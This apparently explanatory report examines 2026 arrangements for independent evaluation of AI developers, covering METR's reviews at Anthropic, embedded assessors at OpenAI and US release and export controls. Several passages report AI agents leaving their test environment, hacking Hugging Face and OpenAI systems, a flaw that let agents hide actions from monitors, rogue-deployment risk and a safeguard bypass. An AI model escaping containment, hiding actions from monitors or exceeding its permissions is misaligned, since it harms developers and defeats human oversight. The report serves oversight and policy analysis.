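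METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The public use is good evidence, but an approver deciding before the release would not have had it. METR said that, given only the Risk Report's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and would have asked for much more information. If METR had held release approval at the time, it might well have delayed the release.

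Anthropic did correct one error. It had counted one of the five staff as a "no", though that person had never directly answered the key question. METR therefore produced two versions of its review. The original assesses the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version drops this objection and a minor one, in anticipation of Anthropic's changes, but keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument. METR recommends reading the original. That seems right, since the updated version alone would give outsiders too good an impression of what Anthropic had first submitted.

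Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but most of the supporting evidence stayed private, including the results of internal research tests, the company's monitoring for signs of faster progress and the full survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in a private supplement. From its previous review, it was also familiar with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the sabotage report. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in leaving out the material on automated research.

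The contract also let Anthropic veto publication of the whole review, but Anthropic did not do so. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to give developers only a right to redact.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a looser arrangement with several developers at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure:

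1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers). It also supplied private information on how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report. The companies saw a draft a week beforehand, but had no right to approve it.

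METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular product, so the report covers models that might never be released, like those behind OpenAI's accidents that summer.

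The agreements had a serious weakness, which METR disclosed. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have left unnoticed, so readers cannot tell whether the four that stayed are representative of those METR approached.

METR also admitted to some restraint. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers and legislators would probably have found a comparison more useful than anything else in the report. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers, which can be true of an evaluator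 even if it takes no money from them.

### The October 2026 arrangement

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in the Reuters report *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

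Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

Anthropic does not give the six evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work with its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but says it will generally try to share details when a question really requires them. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work.

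Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted contents. This last right matters because if METR says a redaction hid something important for no good reason, Anthropic has to defend the redaction to people who are already suspicious.

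CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the bottom tier. Anthropic says it will consider promoting SecureBio after the review. It is sensible to start with limited trust, but a new evaluator that hopes for promotion also has a reason to be agreeable.

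METR's donors pay its staff. Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator itself, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR's funding is already fairly close to this, but the two companies' combined planned spending is about 28 times the total in METR's record of recent funding commitments, and METR's donors can stop giving at any time.

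Some security specialists doubted that the team was large enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents and to leave some important things unread. He is surely right about an audit of the whole company, but a small team can still make substantial progress on a single question, as METR showed three weeks later.

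### The November 2026 assessment

That question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build a better one sooner, dangerous capabilities could arrive with little warning. METR staff investigated from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in a project that was separate from the embedded team's work and started earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and involved around fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. That is little more than half a year of work for one person.

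METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

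The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change. Based on the public numbers alone, the true figure could be anything from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling. METR's team preferred about two, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

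The access seems to have changed the minds of METR's evaluators by showing them something they could not have worked out from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that people who look only at released models can still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace has not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR's own researchers had not expected a large acceleration, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

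*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information.

Outsiders saw far less than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much broader right than it has under the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could give its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its redaction right, and list in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

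Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. "We redacted a lot", he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

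This argument is serious because a detailed account of what makes research faster could do real damage, even though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a second evaluator could still see it under the same confidentiality rules. A second opinion would be especially useful because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of them.

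### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August 2026 report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster AI research.

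Part of the disagreement was over wording. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

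A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence may have been accurate. It was still misleading, because it used an estimate with a wide margin of error to state whether the company was above or below two. Readers with only the public report could not have noticed this, and revealing it required an outsider who had both versions and permission to discuss the difference.

On 10 November, five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Under its policy, either kind of evidence counts. Anthropic therefore reached the conclusion that METR had called plausible, but without agreeing that its July models had already met the threshold.

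It is hard to say how much METR influenced this. McCandlish had already promised, on the day METR published, that Anthropic would report on where it stood against its policy. But METR had made the older position difficult to defend, and Anthropic was about to ask investors to rely on its statements. The statement also has a practical effect, because crossing the threshold can make an outside review of a Risk Report compulsory.

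### What METR can see, publish and stop

METR's rights have not grown in a straight line, because each project had its own agreement.

| Project | What METR could see | What Anthropic could keep from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of May 2026 | The Risk Report, a private supplement and answers to questions | The entire review |
| Frontier Risk Report | Its most capable internal model and private information about its use | Its own private information; it could also withdraw silently |
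| Acceleration assessment of November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Information in narrow, agreed categories |

None of these agreements gave METR stop authority. METR staff have also tested some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found weaknesses, but there too Anthropic decided whether to act on the results.

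Almost four months passed between 15 July 2026, when METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold, and the company's statement on 10 November. In that time Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models, called Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was inside the company for most of the period and had the private report, but its warning reached the public only after both models had been trained.

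The embedded team may shorten this delay, since its members are there all the time and do not have to start a new investigation for each question. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing, and a bank that dislikes the findings cannot choose a different regulator. METR's team reports to METR, which can publish a critical assessment but must rely on Anthropic, its investors or a government to respond.

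## OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI also let METR into its offices in the summer of 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had left their test environment in July and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI investigated and invited three outsiders to independently assess the agents' behaviour.

### Six days on site

The three were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered matters such as which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had hidden what they were doing. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

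The investigators could describe the agents' conduct, but the agreement left out several questions that probably matter more to the public: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period they examined, which ended on 13 July, before the agents compromised more of its own infrastructure.

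*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main limits on the investigators' access. First, they could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just helped to hack a company, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the model had written, and could not rerun it with different instructions to see what had caused the behaviour. Second, they could not search OpenAI's records directly, so they had to ask for data.

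OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts (each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their own drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they thought captured a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Two days would not have been enough, since they learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name.

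The extra data was more than the three investigators could read themselves in six days. Each would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the hack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

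As a result, Wijk and colleagues were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. Their basic account of events is probably sound, because they could trace messages to the agents that sent them. Their impressions of the agents' motives and deceptiveness are less reliable, because these depended more on Sol's summaries.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it limited word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators said that the report noted any other redactions important to their conclusions. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood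 by their conclusions.

### What OpenAI changed

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood carried out a separate review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

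The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards. The patches are the clearest change OpenAI has made in response to outside findings, although METR and Redwood have not verified them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. CNA reported that the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

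OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the review, so it is hard to say which gaps it would have found alone. An earlier gap shows why a second look was useful. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of agent traffic, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. The figure may have been accurate for the activity it described, but readers could not tell from it that these monitors did not cover the tests. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

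### The November agreements

Until 2026, outside evaluators of OpenAI's models mostly tested early copies before release, a practice OpenAI has supported since GPT-4. In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that evaluate or study AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | What it publishes |
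|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | Its findings |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The tests, their results and selected models | Its findings, except those on internal-only models |
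| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | General lessons as the work proceeds |

OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that the assessors would publish independently, but that it could redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can have much the same effect as a veto if the finding concerns a model that OpenAI is about to release.

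Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This is a better arrangement than the reviewers of the monitoring system had in the summer.

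METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have tentatively agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope. Access to a training run is still valuable because behaviour that appears partway through may no longer be visible in the finished model. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model generated remarks that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

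Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This is the closest any of the four assessors comes to release approval, but Transluce would only study how OpenAI makes those decisions.

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consultancy than a check on OpenAI. thezvi mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a developer's possible purchase of its evaluator is a conflict of interest that needs monitoring.

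### Access to staff

Critics have objected most to the restrictions on talking to OpenAI's employees. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees.

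Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need either confirmation from OpenAI or the records, and OpenAI controls access to those. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours or misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI considerable influence over the most awkward evidence.

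Employees may be cautious anyway. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after watching outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access following Altman's promise.

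OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. These are fair points about a pilot, but employees do not need permission to talk to each other, so the November terms fall well short of what Altman promised. thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

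### Why developers want limits

Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. An evaluator working on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests separate offices, company devices and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must similarly wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule may pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival.

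A cooling-off period is less effective when an organisation assesses several developers at once, as METR does. Anthropic's requirement that the embedded METR team work separately from its colleagues seems better suited to that situation.

Security is a less convincing reason for keeping evaluators out. Remote testing often requires a developer to send credentials over the internet, whereas evaluators on site can use machines that the developer controls. Live tests might set off false alarms, but the developer can label the evaluators' traffic. There is a stronger case for caution about the barriers that contain AI agents, because leaked details could help an attacker. Nobody appears to have tried an embedded assessment devoted to those barriers, although the Hugging Face hack showed how important they are.

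Legal exposure is the most difficult problem, because an evaluator's report can become evidence in court. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has an immediate reason to consider this risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the November announcement, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

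Contracts can require evaluators to tell the developer about a legal demand and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that developers will have to bear most of the remaining risk, because assessments are partly meant to uncover improprieties. While assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid the risk of creating evidence against themselves by refusing to be assessed, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

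### AEF-1 and the evaluators' own independence

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position with a common standard called AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and sets out "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it includes questions about the conditions under which an evaluation took place and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

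The AEF-1 standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five for SecureBio's test of its Astra model, and SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of the test, ended up with four. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let readers see that the test had taken a fifth of the recommended minimum. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described the GPT-4 trial in India, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

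*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also takes its conditions for evaluators on editorial control, conflicts of interest and commercial ties from the Forum. METR does well on financial independence but has other connections to disclose. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies, which looks like the kind of commercial tie the Forum warns against.

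The Forum has a potential conflict of interest of its own, because its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which now works inside OpenAI. This is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, but it means that evaluators are largely setting the standards for their own independence.

### Seven design questions

AEF-1 leaves open much of what an embedded assessment should look like. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 before either company had announced its detailed terms, divides the problem into seven questions and recommends an answer to each:

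1. **What should evaluators examine?** At least the monitoring of internal agents, the barriers and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout training and use.
2. **How should they gather information?** By testing systems, talking to staff and reading documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request should explain why.
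3. **How long should an assessment last?** It should be continuous, because models and safeguards change quickly. A flexible period is the next best choice, since a fixed deadline may discourage evaluators from following up surprises.
4. **When should it take place?** Serious incidents and major changes should prompt extra investigations. If continuous work is not yet possible, there should be regular reviews. Unannounced visits give a truer picture of normal conditions but are hard to organise.
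5. **What should the contract protect?** Access, sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and evaluators who test within the agreed scope and report their findings.
6. **What should the public learn?** Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions. Developers should publish a response explaining which recommendations they will follow and why they reject any others.
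7. **Who should hear about serious problems?** A named senior employee first, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government body if the others fail to act.

Applying these recommendations to the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced gives a rough comparison.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | **Partly met:** alignment and some monitoring, but no assessment devoted to the barriers around agents | **Mostly met:** METR can report on risks, incidents and practices in general |
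| Information | **Partly met:** selected material, approved staff contacts and no Slack | **Mostly met:** METR sees roughly what internal risk assessors see |
| Duration | **Not met:** short pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo | **Met:** METR has an ongoing presence |
| Timing | **Partly met:** OpenAI invited investigators after the hack, at its own discretion | **Mostly met:** evaluators are already there when something happens |
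| Contract | **Partly met:** OpenAI approves team members in many cases | **Partly met:** METR is financially independent, but Accenture is not |
| Publication | **Partly met:** Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | **Mostly met:** METR can dispute redactions, but bottom-tier evaluators need permission to publish |
| Escalation | **Unclear** | **Unclear** |

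Anthropic does better in the comparison, mainly because METR's team can stay and Anthropic's employees can talk to that team fairly freely. The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it is, because most of its scores depend on METR, the only evaluator in its top tier.

OpenAI's four assessors use different methods, such as testing behaviour and studying a model's internal workings, so they may be less likely to miss the same things. The table does not show this advantage. But because METR is present at both companies, a mistaken assumption at METR could weaken the checks on two leading developers at once.

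The announced terms do not make clear whether either company's evaluators can take an unresolved concern directly to its board. This matters especially at OpenAI, where letting Apollo or METR report directly to the Safety and Security Committee would give the people with authority to stop a release a source of information that management does not control. Anthropic could similarly let its evaluators report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither company would have to give evaluators any new power over releases.

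The final step, reporting to government, is harder to arrange. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes it for cases such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law. The contract would name the government body and set the threshold for reporting. The evaluator would then send that body a largely unredacted report. Developers may refuse to sign such a contract while assessments are voluntary. Even if they signed, the report would help only if the government body had the expertise to understand it and the power to act on it.

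## US government control of releases in 2026

The obvious US body to receive such a report is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It has some of the expertise but no power to act on what it finds. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary and the White House began deciding when some models could be released, although Congress had not passed a law letting the government license them.

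### Claude Mythos and the May testing agreements

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, which helps criminals break into systems but also helps companies repair them first. Anthropic therefore gave it to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At this stage Anthropic alone decided who could use the model.

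Mythos alarmed governments, banks and utilities, and soon after, CAISI expanded its testing. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

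News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, or none. This helps testers find dangerous abilities that safeguards can hide but someone could later unlock. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements were voluntary and gave CAISI no authority over releases, so a developer could launch a model even after CAISI told it the model was dangerous.

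CAISI's position was also insecure. The Biden administration had set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Congress had never given it permanent legal standing. In April 2026 the Trump administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

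Burns had dealt with the financial conflict, leaving only a past connection to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting. It is reasonable to worry about evaluators who come from developers, but if such a connection disqualifies someone from running CAISI, the next director has a reason to avoid any finding that seems to favour the company.

### The June executive order

In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June set the maximum at 30 days.

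The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and protects classified systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
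2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

One clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Another prevents the order from creating any legally enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's classification cannot rely on the order to challenge it in court.

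The procedure covers fewer risks than developers test for. A model that could help design a pathogen, or that was good at escaping human control, would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, but the order doesn't mention CAISI and gives its parent agency only a consulting role. The order also sets no date or condition for public release, since the 30 days run only until the developer shares the model with trusted partners.

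The argument over whether a review should last 14, 30 or 90 days involved a lot of money. The invented model has benefits of $4bn a year and a 0.1% chance of a $1,000bn disaster. Assuming a review delays the launch by its full length, a 14-day review costs society about $150m and is worthwhile if it removes at least 15% of the risk. A 30-day review has to remove about a third. A 90-day review costs nearly $1bn, so it has to remove almost all of the risk, which no test of a frontier model is likely to do. For the riskier model, with a 1% chance of disaster, even a 90-day review would be worthwhile if it removed a tenth of the risk.

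### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a much stronger step under a different law. He sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its newest models, without an export licence. The ban applied worldwide, including inside the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the company, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

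This was stop authority in the full sense, and it extended to Anthropic's internal use of the models. A year earlier, by contrast, Lutnick had presented CAISI's new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security".

The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a tip from a US company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could access their full hacking abilities.

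Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

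Fable 5 had undergone more outside testing than most models. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrower bypass, and said that recalling models over such bypasses would stop almost all new releases in the industry.

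That seems right if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said, but Anthropic had a lot to gain from saying so. The government published neither its evidence nor the letter, so outsiders had only one side's account. Outsiders face the same problem when a developer removes evidence from an evaluator's report.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, the department can tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its products might reach foreign military intelligence.

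The department gives this sort of notice in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which it does not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department fairly often sends these letters to chip companies to restrict sales to particular buyers, many of them in China.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic went well beyond this practice. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Although the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, the letter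 covered every foreign person, regardless of nationality or occupation.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order before Anthropic did, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic complied and tried to persuade the government to change its mind.

The negotiations were quick. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

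The controls lasted 18 days, a long time for a company to have its leading product offline. Lawsuits usually take much longer, so a right to sue is of little use as an appeal here unless a court can suspend an order within a day or two. The company's practical remedy was to satisfy the official who had issued the order, which gives that official influence over the company well beyond safety.

The Pentagon dispute led some observers to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic had described Mythos as far ahead of other models in cybersecurity. Both explanations could be true. As Just Security pointed out, the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment.

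### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

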